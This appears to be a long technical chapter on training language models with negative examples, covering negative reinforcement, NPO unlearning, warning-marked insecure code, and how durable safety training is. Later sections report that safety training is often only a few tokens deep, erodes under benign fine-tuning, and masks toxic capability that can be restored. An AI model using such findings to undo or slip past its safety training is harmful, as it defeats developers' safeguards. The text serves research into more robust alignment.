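A preference pair contains a better answer and a worse one, but a developer may have only bad answers, such as responses that users complained about, programs that failed, or text that leaked personal details. The developer can penalise the model for these answers, train it to imitate them, or train it to imitate them with a label marking them as bad. Penalising bad answers can raise test scores and, surprisingly, so can imitating them.

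### Penalising wrong answers and ignoring right ones

Mathematics allows a clean test because a program can check each final answer. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) split the usual reward, +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, into its two parts and trained on each separately. One run only raised the probability of the model's correct answers, and another only lowered the probability of its incorrect ones. They compared these runs with PPO and GRPO, which use both kinds of answer. The models trained on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, writing eight answers to each of 1,024 problems per batch.

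The score is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Zhu and colleagues sampled n answers to each problem, counted the c correct ones, and averaged

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If 2 of 256 answers are correct, pass@1 is 0.8%, pass@128 is 75% and pass@256 is 100%. A low k measures how reliably a model solves a problem, and a high k measures whether it ever does. Here are the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three tests.

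| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 | AMC23, k = 1 | AMC23, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Incorrect answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
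| Both, correct at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Training that only penalised incorrect answers brought first-attempt accuracy on MATH to within a percentage point of PPO. Reinforcing only correct answers also improved first-attempt accuracy, but it made the model's answers less varied. With eight attempts at each MATH problem, this model solved 84.1%, compared with 88.4% for the untrained model. Entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability, dropped quickly when training used only correct answers and stayed close to its original level when training used only incorrect ones.

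The abstract slightly overstates the result when it claims an improvement over the untrained model at every k up to 256. On MATH and AMC23, the scores at k = 256 are the same as before training. The AIME score rose, but only by two problems out of 30. AIME answers are also whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would hit the right one within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. At high k, a model can therefore raise its score on this test just by varying its answers. Penalising mistakes mostly helped the model solve, in fewer attempts, problems it could already solve given enough attempts.

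Pushing down an unlikely answer can lower the probability of every answer except the most likely one, as the softmax example showed. But the model in this experiment writes its own training answers, so training seldom penalises an unlikely token. In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, the push on a token with probability p is proportional to p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.01 when p is 0.01. The push is equally weak when p is 0.99, which protects near-certain tokens, such as those required by grammar, when they occur in a wrong solution. Training also stops on any problem that the model no longer gets wrong.

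The second model, Qwen3-4B, has an optional thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with that mode off. Reinforcing correct answers did not improve its first-attempt score on MATH, but penalising mistakes raised it to 94.0%. That is close to the 94.5% the model reaches in thinking mode, so it evidently had the skill before training began.

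### When the model is rarely right

A penalty can only shift probability to answers that the model might already give. Suppose a model answers correctly 60% of the time, and training halves the probability of each wrong answer, then scales all the probabilities up equally so that they sum to 100%. Accuracy rises to 60/80, or 75%. A model that starts at 1.5% would reach only about 3%.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, repeated the experiment on both kinds of task. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 300 steps on either mathematics or SynLogic, a set of synthetic logic puzzles. Operation, the last test in the table, involves calculating with unfamiliar rules.

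| Model and test | Before | Both kinds of answer | Incorrect only | Correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 68.7 | 70.3 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 1.5 | 24.8 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 36.9 | 35.7 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 67.2 | 69.2 |

On SynLogic, training only on mistakes did not improve the model, while training on its rare correct answers improved it considerably. Entropy stayed high in the mistakes-only run here too, so varied answers don't help if they are all wrong.

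Wu and colleagues conclude that the method depends on "model-task alignment", meaning how often a model succeeds at a task in several attempts before training. They class Llama as poorly aligned with mathematics, yet penalising its mistakes there worked about as well as reinforcing its successes. The table better fits the explanation that the method needs a fair share of right answers from the start, and that 32.5% correct was enough.

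The training algorithm, DAPO, may partly explain the failure on SynLogic. It scores each answer relative to the others for the same problem, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. If 1 answer in 16 is correct, it gets a score of +3.87 and each wrong answer gets −0.26. Training only on the wrong answers therefore leaves fifteen small penalties, each for a different mistake. If all sixteen are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A method that gave each wrong answer the full −1 would still penalize mistakes in that case, but the model would still have few correct answers to move towards.

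Memorisation is another possible explanation for the good results in mathematics. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for Llama. They found no such sign of leaked test questions for Operation, where penalising mistakes still helped Llama, so memorisation can't be the only explanation.

### Negative preference optimisation

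*Unlearning* means removing particular content from a trained model, such as private details or dangerous instructions, without damaging the rest. The data consist entirely of answers the model should stop giving. The simplest method, gradient ascent, keeps lowering the log-probability of these answers without limit, which can rapidly degrade the model's general abilities. Researchers call this catastrophic collapse.

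*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes a fix that starts from DPO and deletes the chosen answer. With d(y) again standing for the change in an answer's log-probability since the reference model, the loss for an unwanted answer y is

NPO loss = −(2/β) × log σ( −β × d(y) )

Like the DPO loss, this loss cannot fall below zero. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits this lower bound with preventing collapse. Because the loss cannot fall forever, it has to flatten out, and the push against the bad answer weakens as it does. A step that reduces the loss moves against ∇ log policy(y | x) with a weight of 2 × σ(β × d(y)). The table compares this weight with those for gradient ascent and for KTO on an undesirable answer, taking KTO's reference point as zero and scaling each method's weight to 1 at the start of training.

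| β × d(y) | Gradient ascent | NPO | KTO, undesirable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.76 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −2 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| −4 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

NPO and KTO both give an unwanted answer less weight in training once it has become much less likely than it was at the start. If the answer has become more likely instead, NPO gives it more weight, while KTO gives it less because the label may be wrong. Unlike DPO's weight, NPO's depends only on how much the probability of the unwanted answer has changed.

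β sets how soon the push fades. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) uses a β of 0.9, at which the weight is down to 0.24 when an answer is about a ninth as likely as before. At a β of 0.1, the same point comes only when the answer is about two billionths as likely. As β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent.

The loss doesn't specify what the model should say instead. A model that has unlearned someone's address should decline to give one, but inventing a different address would reduce the loss just as well. Wang and colleagues applied their endpoint probing to NPO on two small Llama models and found that its updates pointed steadily towards the answers the models ended up giving, even though the data contained no target answers. That consistency doesn't show that the answers were good.

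### Imitating wrong answers

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* that SFT on wrong solutions can make a model more accurate. Small Qwen 2.5 models that had already learned to reason step by step through reinforcement learning wrote solutions to MATH problems. Larger Qwen 2.5 models then trained on the solutions with wrong final answers, on those with right ones, or on all of them. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests and GPQA, a multiple-choice science test.

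| Student | Teacher | Before | Wrong only | Right only | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B (mathematics version) | 1.5B | 30.7 | 43.8 | 50.8 | 45.6 |
| 14B | 7B | 35.9 | 50.3 | 53.2 | 50.0 |
| 32B | 14B | 38.9 | 55.9 | 59.8 | 58.7 |

Every student model improved after training on wrong solutions, though less than after training on right ones. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the solutions' structure. A wrong solution can still break a problem into steps, carry them out in order and state a result, and students learned to do the same even when the arithmetic was wrong. In one example, the student kept its teacher's plan and corrected the calculation. The teacher's accuracy mattered less than whether it had been trained to reason. The 7B student scored 71.2% on mathematics problems after learning from a 1.5B teacher with that training, and 67.2% after learning from a 32B teacher without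 it.

Some of the gain may simply come from learning to give answers in a usable form. Before training, the 7B student scored 14.1% on GPQA, well below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions, probably because it was failing to do this. Training on wrong mathematical solutions raised the score to 35.9%, slightly more than training on right ones did.

The sets of right and wrong solutions covered different problems and differed in size. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, avoided this problem by taking 19,000 right and 19,000 wrong answers to the same questions, all from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Qwen2.5-14B scored 52.75% on AIME 2024 after training on the right answers and 41.67% after training on the wrong ones. On AIME 2025, the scores were 39.42% and 34.00%. The standard instruction-tuned version of the model scored 10.00% and 13.33%.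 (Yang and colleagues trained the untuned version, so these two figures only roughly indicate the starting point.)

When Yang and colleagues read the wrong answers, they found many sound steps, including checks, corrections and fresh attempts. A penalty on the whole answer makes these steps less likely along with the mistake. Their method splits each wrong answer into steps and has two judge models mark every step. For steps that both mark as sound, training multiplies the penalty by a coefficient between −1 and 1. If the penalty is −0.75, a coefficient of 0.2 reduces it to −0.15, and a coefficient of −0.5 changes it to +0.375, which encourages those steps. They report better results than with several methods that penalise every step equally.

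Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on mathematics problems rose from about 60% to 70% when it copied a weaker model's mistakes, and from 63% to 76% when training made its own mistakes less likely. The two kinds of training act on different properties of a wrong answer. Copying taught the model a way of working it hadn't been using, while penalizing mistakes removed errors from a way of working it already had, and neither required it to learn much new mathematics.

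A model that already reasons well may gain nothing from more imitation. Yang and colleagues also trained a 14B model that had learned from R1's answers on a large scale. Further SFT on only its correct answers lowered its AIME 2024 score by 7.5 points, and every method that also penalised wrong answers did better.

### Imitating bad code with a warning

*Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tested whether a model can learn from mistakes marked with warnings, as students do from textbooks. Enkhbayar fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on clean code mixed with a smaller amount of other material. In one condition, this material was insecure code presented as correct, and in another it was insecure code marked with warnings such as "DO NOT USE". The table shows how often the resulting models wrote insecure code when asked for code such as database queries and file operations.

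| Extra training material | Outputs with insecure code | Outputs with warning text |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% | 0% |
| Insecure code, unmarked | 83.3% | 0% |
| Insecure code with warnings | 76.7% | 100% |
| Descriptions of vulnerabilities, without code | 33.3% | 12% |
| Passing references, such as fiction about hacking | 23.3% | 0% |
| Extra secure code | 10.0% | 0% |

The paper does not state how many outputs each rate is based on, but all six rates for insecure code are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 outputs per condition. With that sample size, the 6.7-point difference between marked and unmarked code has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The warnings might have cut insecure code by a quarter or had no effect, so finding the two conditions "statistically indistinguishable" does not show that they are equally harmful. The rise from 16.7% to 76.7%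 is far too large to be due to chance, but the smaller differences, such as the apparent doubling after descriptions of vulnerabilities, could be.

The warning text appeared in every output, including the 23% without the insecure code. The model had learned to write warnings, but not to connect them reliably with the insecure code. This follows from the SFT loss, which raises the probability of both the warning and the insecure code after it.

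Korbak and colleagues also trained on marked bad text and got much better results, but they marked the good text too, and the user puts the good marker at the start of the prompt. Enkhbayar's clean code had no marker, and the test prompts didn't specify which kind of code to write. Marking bad text can help if the prompt includes the opposite marker when the model is used.

Enkhbayar's deeper explanation is that the model represents describing a vulnerability and introducing one in the same way. The evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature, associated with code execution, was strongly active for insecure code with or without a warning and nearly inactive for safe code. But the outputs with and without a warning contain the same insecure code, so the overlap is unsurprising. The measurements also come from a different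 model, Gemma-2-2B.

The attempts to repair the model by prompting are hard to interpret. Giving the model safety instructions or the role of a security expert had no effect, while telling it that its training might be compromised cut the rate to zero. A prompt that dismissed security raised the rate from 7% to 20%, but the paper does not explain why this test started at 7% when the trained model's rate was 76.7%.

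Evidence from another field supports this. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents that flag a claim as false, and the models came to treat the claim as true. According to a news report, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, one claim concerned the singer Ed Sheeran and the 100 metres, and trained models still expected him to win a race "by a massive margin". Repeating the denial many times did not remove the effect. Specific corrections, such as naming the real winner, reduced the average belief rate over six claims to 39.9%. The effect also occurred with documents written as warnings.

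The wording of the warning may matter more than these results suggest. In informal experiments described on the forum LessWrong, gabeorosan found that plainly stating that a document was false mostly had little effect on models' belief in it. Attributing the document to a known author of fiction, or having a credible expert deny it, significantly reduced belief. This is compatible with the news report, in which presenting the documents as fictitious did not remove the effect but may have reduced it. A commenter on the forum's page for *Negation Neglect* asked whether the effect ever occurs outside such experiments, since ordinary training already includes a great deal of fiction. Perhaps ordinary text surrounds a false claim with more contrary evidence than a fine-tuning set does.

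### Asking for anything but the usual answer

Models also struggle when the "not" is in the prompt. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then the same questions with a negation. Depending on the model, they repeated 37% to 71% of their initially correct answers when the question was negated. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated about half. Models were more likely to repeat answers they had been more confident in.

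Yoon and colleagues then trained Gemma 3-12B to improve its results, using SFT, unlikelihood training, DPO and their own method, ALiT. They measured how often the answer changed, and how often a changed answer was still of the right type, such as a city when the question asks for one. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of questions with a suitable new answer. Diversity is one minus the share of the most common answer within each type. These figures are for held-out questions from the dataset used in training.

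| Training | Answer changed | Right type, if changed | Suitable new answer | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 99.7% | 58.0% | 90.9% |
| SFT | 96.8% | 100.0% | 96.8% | 8.0% |
| Unlikelihood | 99.95% | 54.0% | 53.9% | 75.2% |
| DPO | 100.0% | 42.8% | 42.8% | 73.6% |
| ALiT | 96.6% | 99.9% | 96.4% | 86.5% |

DPO and unlikelihood training almost completely eliminated the forbidden answer, but the new answers were so often of the wrong type that both methods made the model worse at giving a suitable answer. SFT kept the type right by learning a few stock answers, and about 92% of its answers of a given type were identical. For example, always answering "Paris" works unless "Paris" is the forbidden answer, as it might be for a question about France. When the stock answer was the forbidden one, SFT lowered the rate of changed answers from 34.2% to 18.8%.

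ALiT builds on the shift that a negation already causes in the model's logits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Madrid" has a logit of 10 and "Paris" 6 for the ordinary question, and that adding "not" changes them to 8 and 7, so "Madrid" is still the more likely answer. Doubling the shift gives 6 and 8, which puts "Paris" ahead by 2. ALiT enlarges the shift until some alternative leads by a margin that grows with the model's original confidence, then trains the model to reproduce the resulting distribution. A second term keeps the model's answers to ordinary questions unchanged. Unlike a penalty on "Madrid", this training specifies how likely every alternative should be. ALiT was tested on one model, and questions with one-word answers are an easy case because the model already has sensible alternatives.

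### The argument for prohibitions over preferences

In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) argues from results like those of Zhu and colleagues that developers should train models mainly on what people reject. The position paper has no experiments of its own, and its argument has four premises.

1. Preferences depend on context and on many qualities that affect one another, so no finite set of comparisons can specify them. Training then picks up surface signs of quality, such as agreement with the user.
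2. Prohibitions are separate, stable rules, and a judge can check each one without knowing everything else that people value.
3. Each new prohibition shrinks the range of permitted answers and never reopens what an earlier one closed.
4. After enough prohibitions, almost anything the model might still say is acceptable, because pretraining has already made it competent.

Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive preferences, and would reserve prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and consistency.

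The experiments with negative-only training do not test the first premise, though it is plausible, and judges who reward agreement are a real problem for comparisons. In Zhu and colleagues' study, the same program identified the right and wrong answers, so both signals were equally discrete and easy to check. Penalising mistakes preserved diversity better because of how the updates worked, not because of the quality of the labels. The SynLogic puzzles were just as easy to check, yet the negative signal failed there while the positive one worked.

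Checking a final answer is also easier than locating a fault. Yang and colleagues' wrong answers contained many correct steps, and labeling the whole text "wrong" marks those steps as wrong too. Whether an answer is bad can also depend on the prompt. "Madrid" can be right or wrong depending on one word in the question, and in Wang, Lu and colleagues' clock example, a failed answer would have been good for another prompt. The second premise best fits rules that hold in nearly every context, such as a ban on instructions for making a nerve agent.

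The third premise is true of a list of rules, where removing one answer leaves the others unchanged. It is not true of a model in training, because lowering the probability of one answer raises the probability of others. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, lowering the probability of some refusals made the models comply more often. Rules can also conflict. When someone asks what to do about an overdose, a ban on giving medical advice without an examination is incompatible with a ban on leaving someone without help in an emergency.

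The fourth premise holds better for some models than for others. It fits Qwen well on mathematics, where most of the remaining answers were correct after training removed the mistakes. On SynLogic, where Qwen began at 1.5% accuracy, nearly all the remaining answers were wrong. In safety training, a capable model might have many harmless replies available, which favours Cheng's argument, but a harmless reply can still be evasive or false.

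Cheng also cites KTO and Constitutional AI in support, but KTO's recommended weights usually favour desirable examples. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training with written principles, the model critiques its answers and then revises them, as Cheng describes, so it also produces better answers to learn from. Cheng's main prediction is that more capable models will give shorter and denser answers because they have learned what to leave out. Even if the prediction is true, it would be weak support, because a model could learn brevity equally well from people who prefer short answers.

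### What avoidance needs besides a penalty

Negative examples can improve results when combined with positive ones, even if they are nearly useless alone. On SynLogic, Qwen scored 1.5% after training on mistakes alone, 24.8% after training on successes alone and 42.6% after training on both. Llama scored 0.0%, 13.0% and 21.0%. The runs that used both also had more training data, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a model needs some source of acceptable answers before a penalty can steer it towards them. A developer has to supply these answers if the model seldom gives them, but positive examples can have as little as a tenth of the usual weight if it already gives them often, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

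The penalty also has to target the part of the answer that is wrong. Labeling a whole answer is adequate when the answer is short or when the model produces enough varied attempts for the sound parts to appear in correct answers too. For long reasoning, labeling individual steps avoids penalizing the sound ones. If an answer is wrong only in some contexts, the training data need examples of the contexts where it is right. Under SFT, a written warning that an answer is bad does not target the error, protect the sound parts, or show the model when the answer is right.

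Finally, the test has to measure what replaces the bad answer. In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, DPO would have ranked first if judged only by how often the forbidden answer came back, because it never did, but more than half of the replacements were of the wrong type.

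## How well the trained behaviour lasts

A model may stop giving a bad answer because training has made that answer unlikely, or because the model can no longer produce it. A short test can't show which has happened. If training cuts the answer's probability from one in ten to one in a million, the answer will almost certainly not appear in a thousand samples, but a different prompt or a little more training may make it common again.

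Researchers can measure four aspects of durability separately: whether the behaviour holds on unfamiliar prompts, whether it lasts throughout a long conversation, whether it survives later fine-tuning on unrelated data, and whether preference training preserves the skills the model learned in SFT. The most useful experiment compares a model after SFT alone with the same model after both SFT and preference training.

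### Unfamiliar prompts

Karouzos and colleagues ran a summarisation experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, and the table compares the win rates on Reddit posts and on news articles.

| Training on Reddit data | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| SFT, then KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 30.0 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
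| SFT, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |

In Karouzos and colleagues' results, DPO scored 30 points higher than SFT on Reddit and 22 points higher on news, so nearly three-quarters of its gain carried over to a kind of text that the preference data did not contain. The proportion was about the same for KTO, which gained 21 points on Reddit and 15 on news. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that methods trained on fixed answers, such as DPO, over-specialise, but they judge generalisation by the gap between the Reddit and news scores. Even the untrained model had a gap of 29 points, so the news references may be harder to beat.

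GRPO's gap is small mainly because it improved so little on Reddit. Its news score is within a point of DPO's.

SFT carried over poorly in the safety experiment. After SFT on cybercrime data, the two models' safety scores on prompts about violence were 39% to 42%, whereas OLMo-3-7B had scored 48% before any training. DPO and KTO without SFT improved on that starting score. Endpoint probing may help explain this, as Wang and colleagues found that late in DPO, the push on rejected answers moved their model towards its final answers on unfamiliar prompts. Karouzos and colleagues tested each kind of transfer in one direction only, so a model trained on news might not do as well on Reddit.

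### Long conversations

A long conversation is a kind of unfamiliar prompt, because everything written so far becomes part of the prompt. The summarisation prompts each require only one answer, so they don't test this. In Wang, Lu and colleagues' three-turn test, ordinary DPO raised the first-turn score but lowered the third-turn score, which is a reason for caution. However, three turns is much shorter than a long conversation, and the test measured how well models follow instructions, not whether they avoid particular answers. A better test would give the same model the same request at the first, tenth and fiftieth turns, both before and after preference training.

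### Fine-tuning on unrelated data

Companies often fine-tune a finished chat model for a narrow task without intending to change how it handles dangerous requests. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT in this way, then gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers. "Constrained" is a modified form of SFT that limits how much the first five tokens can change.

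| New task | Llama: before | SFT | Constrained | Gemma: before | SFT | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising dialogues | 1.5 | 23.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Writing database queries | 1.5 | 15.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| School mathematics | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

Further training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, but the effect depends on the model and the task. After training on dialogue summarisation, Llama gave harmful answers to almost a quarter of the requests, while Gemma hardly changed.

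The constrained version works much like NPO in reverse. For each token of a training answer, it multiplies the ordinary SFT update by

2 × σ( −β × change in the token's log-probability )

so the push weakens as the token becomes more likely than it was in the original chat model. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. When a token has become 2.7 times as likely, the weight is 0.24 at a β of 2 but still 0.95 at a β of 0.1. The models learned the new tasks almost as well as with ordinary SFT, although Llama's mathematics score was 37.4% where ordinary SFT had reached 41.7%.

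Both chat models had already been through their developers' full training, so the experiment doesn't show whether preference training made them more durable than SFT alone would have.

### The first few tokens

Protecting five tokens can make such a difference because safety training seems to mostly affect the start of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the harmful requests, and Gemma began with "I am unable" for 96.7%. Qi and colleagues then took the pretrained models, which had no safety training, and started their answers with the first words of a refusal. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2% and 16% for Llama, depending on the wording, and from 85.4% to between 1% and 14% for Gemma. The models had already learned to continue a refusal during pretraining, so safety training could succeed just by teaching them to begin one.

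Qi and colleagues compared the chat model's next-token predictions with the pretrained model's at every position in a set of harmful answers. The KL divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Once an answer had begun harmfully, the two models predicted similar continuations.

Training can make a whole answer unlikely by making just one of its tokens unlikely. If the first token becomes a thousand times less likely and the rest don't change, the log-probability of the whole answer falls by 6.9. Lowering the log-probability of each of 100 tokens by 0.069 would have the same total effect. The DPO and KTO losses are the same in both cases because they use the sum over all tokens. But only the change spread over 100 tokens makes the model less likely to continue a harmful answer that has already started.

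Ordinary training data do little to correct this. Qi and colleagues point out that people writing examples for SFT would not naturally begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely writes a harmful opening, so it has few chances to learn how to continue from one. Qi and colleagues therefore constructed examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal, and trained Llama on 256 of them, mixed with its own answers to harmless prompts. The difference from the pretrained model then extended much further into the answers, and later fine-tuning on harmless tasks weakened safety less. The win rate on general prompts fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

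Standard DPO has some effect on the later tokens of an answer, but a staged curriculum can strengthen it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly DPO suppressed each token in 200 rejected answers. At positions 20 to 100, suppression averaged 3.3 across three models with standard DPO and 9.0 with a staged curriculum.

A model can also detect harm without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn at various points in an answer and examined the model's internal state there. The later the tokens were inserted, the more clearly that state distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones. The distinction was much weaker at the answer's own tokens, so the link between detecting harm and stopping may be the shallow part.

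### Reverting after further training

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that fine-tuned models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining, a tendency they call *elasticity*. Their theory treats a language model as a text compressor, because a model that predicts text well can also be used to store it in less space. According to the theory, when a little new data disturbs a model trained on a large dataset and a small one, its compression of each dataset worsens in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If the pretraining set were a thousand times the size of the fine-tuning set, the fine-tuned behaviour would degrade roughly a thousand times more than the pretrained behaviour. They compare this to two springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

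The experiments matter more than the theorem because the theorem assumes that the model learns all the datasets together, whereas real fine-tuning comes after pretraining. The theorem also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, an assumption that Ji and colleagues list as its main limitation.

In one experiment, researchers saved three versions of a model during SFT, then trained each version on the others' answers. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. But the two directions used different answers, and the earlier versions' answers may have been easier to predict. Some of the differences were also tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

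In the other experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. The models trained on the most positive reviews wrote the most positive text at first, but the least positive text after the second stage. During that stage, positivity fell steeply and then levelled off. An ordinary learning curve would explain the levelling off, but not why models trained on more positive reviews ended up less positive. A similar pattern appeared for safe and unsafe conversation. The initial fall was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

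Training on negative reviews first and positive ones second also produced elasticity, so the effect isn't limited to good behaviour. However, the second stage directly opposes the first, which makes it a much harsher test than fine-tuning on an unrelated task. The first stage was always SFT, and DPO was used only in the second, so we can't tell from these results whether preference training lasts longer than SFT. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies the idea to individual training examples and proposes that those with the largest gradients, where the new target differs most from the model's current prediction, cause most of the reversion.

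### Inside models trained to avoid toxicity

If a behaviour can return so quickly, the model has probably kept the means to produce it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for those means in GPT-2 medium, a small model with 24 layers. Each layer contains 4,096 units called neurons, which add to the model's hidden state x as follows:

layer's addition = sum over neurons i of mᵢ × vᵢ, where mᵢ = g(x · kᵢ)

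The key vector kᵢ determines which hidden states activate the neuron, and the value vector vᵢ is what the neuron adds. The function g leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps negative ones close to zero. Training can therefore remove a neuron's contribution either by erasing its value vector or by moving the hidden state to where it no longer activates the neuron.

Lee and colleagues worked in five steps.

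1. They trained a simple classifier, or *probe*, to recognise toxic comments from the model's hidden states. It was right 94% of the time on comments held out from its training, and its weights gave them a direction that represents toxicity.
2. They compared this direction with all the value vectors and kept the 128 most similar. Many of these vectors made swear words or insults more likely.
3. They subtracted one of the vectors from the hidden state while the model wrote. The average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.305, so the vector represented something that affects the output.
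4. They trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, which lowered the score to 0.208.
5. They compared the weights and the neurons' activations before and after DPO.

The weights, including the toxic value vectors, had barely changed. Each had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, where 1 means the same direction. But the toxic value vectors' activations had dropped because many small changes in earlier layers had added up to an offset in the hidden state, which moved it away from the regions where the toxic neurons respond.

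For example, a hypothetical neuron with the key (1, 0) has an activation of about 1.95 when the hidden state is (2, 1). If earlier layers shift the state to (−1, 1), the activation falls to −0.16. The neuron's value vector is unchanged, but the model now adds hardly any of it.

Lee and colleagues could bring the toxicity score back to 0.458, almost exactly where it began, without retraining the model. This shows that DPO had bypassed the model's capacity for toxic output without removing it. Similar weights before and after DPO would not prove this on their own, because the same small changes were enough to transform the output.

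Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, accept that the bypass occurs but explain it differently. They used activation patching, copying the average activations of selected neurons from the DPO model into the original model. If lower activations in toxic neurons explained the effect of DPO, patching only those neurons should reproduce it. The table gives toxicity scores from a different classifier.

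| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium and only 2.5% in Gemma. The rest came from slight shifts in very many neurons. Yang and colleagues sort these into four groups, by whether a neuron's value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. Activations fell in the neurons that point towards toxicity and rose in those that point away. So DPO also strengthened signals opposed to toxicity, which the earlier explanation had left out.

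The four groups contain only neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell during DPO, slightly more than half of all neurons. The patch leaves out the others, which DPO had moved the opposite way, so the result in the last column is less impressive than it looks. A better test used neurons chosen without the DPO model. Changing the activations of 55% of neurons by 1% lowered Llama's score to 0.241, the same as DPO, but the model's text then matched real Wikipedia passages less closely.

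Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO only thinly masks harmful capabilities, so a small disturbance almost anywhere in the network might expose them. Their evidence is about toxic language, which a single direction represents fairly well. When they used three directions to represent toxicity in GPT-2 medium, many neurons pointed towards toxicity along one direction and away from it along another.

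Both studies applied DPO directly to pretrained models, with no SFT version for comparison. Lee and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the reference model spreads the changes so thinly. They contrast their result with that of Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that ordinary fine-tuning on synthetic tasks added a localised "wrapper" in the late layers. In that case too, most of the earlier capabilities remained.

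### Skills learned in SFT

Preference training can damage what SFT has taught, even when the two stages use the same subject matter. In the summarisation experiment, PPO lowered the win rate on Reddit from 59.6% to 44.3%. DPO raised it by 30 points but made the summaries more alike. Sixteen summaries of the same post scored 0.46 for variety of meaning after SFT and 0.24 after DPO.

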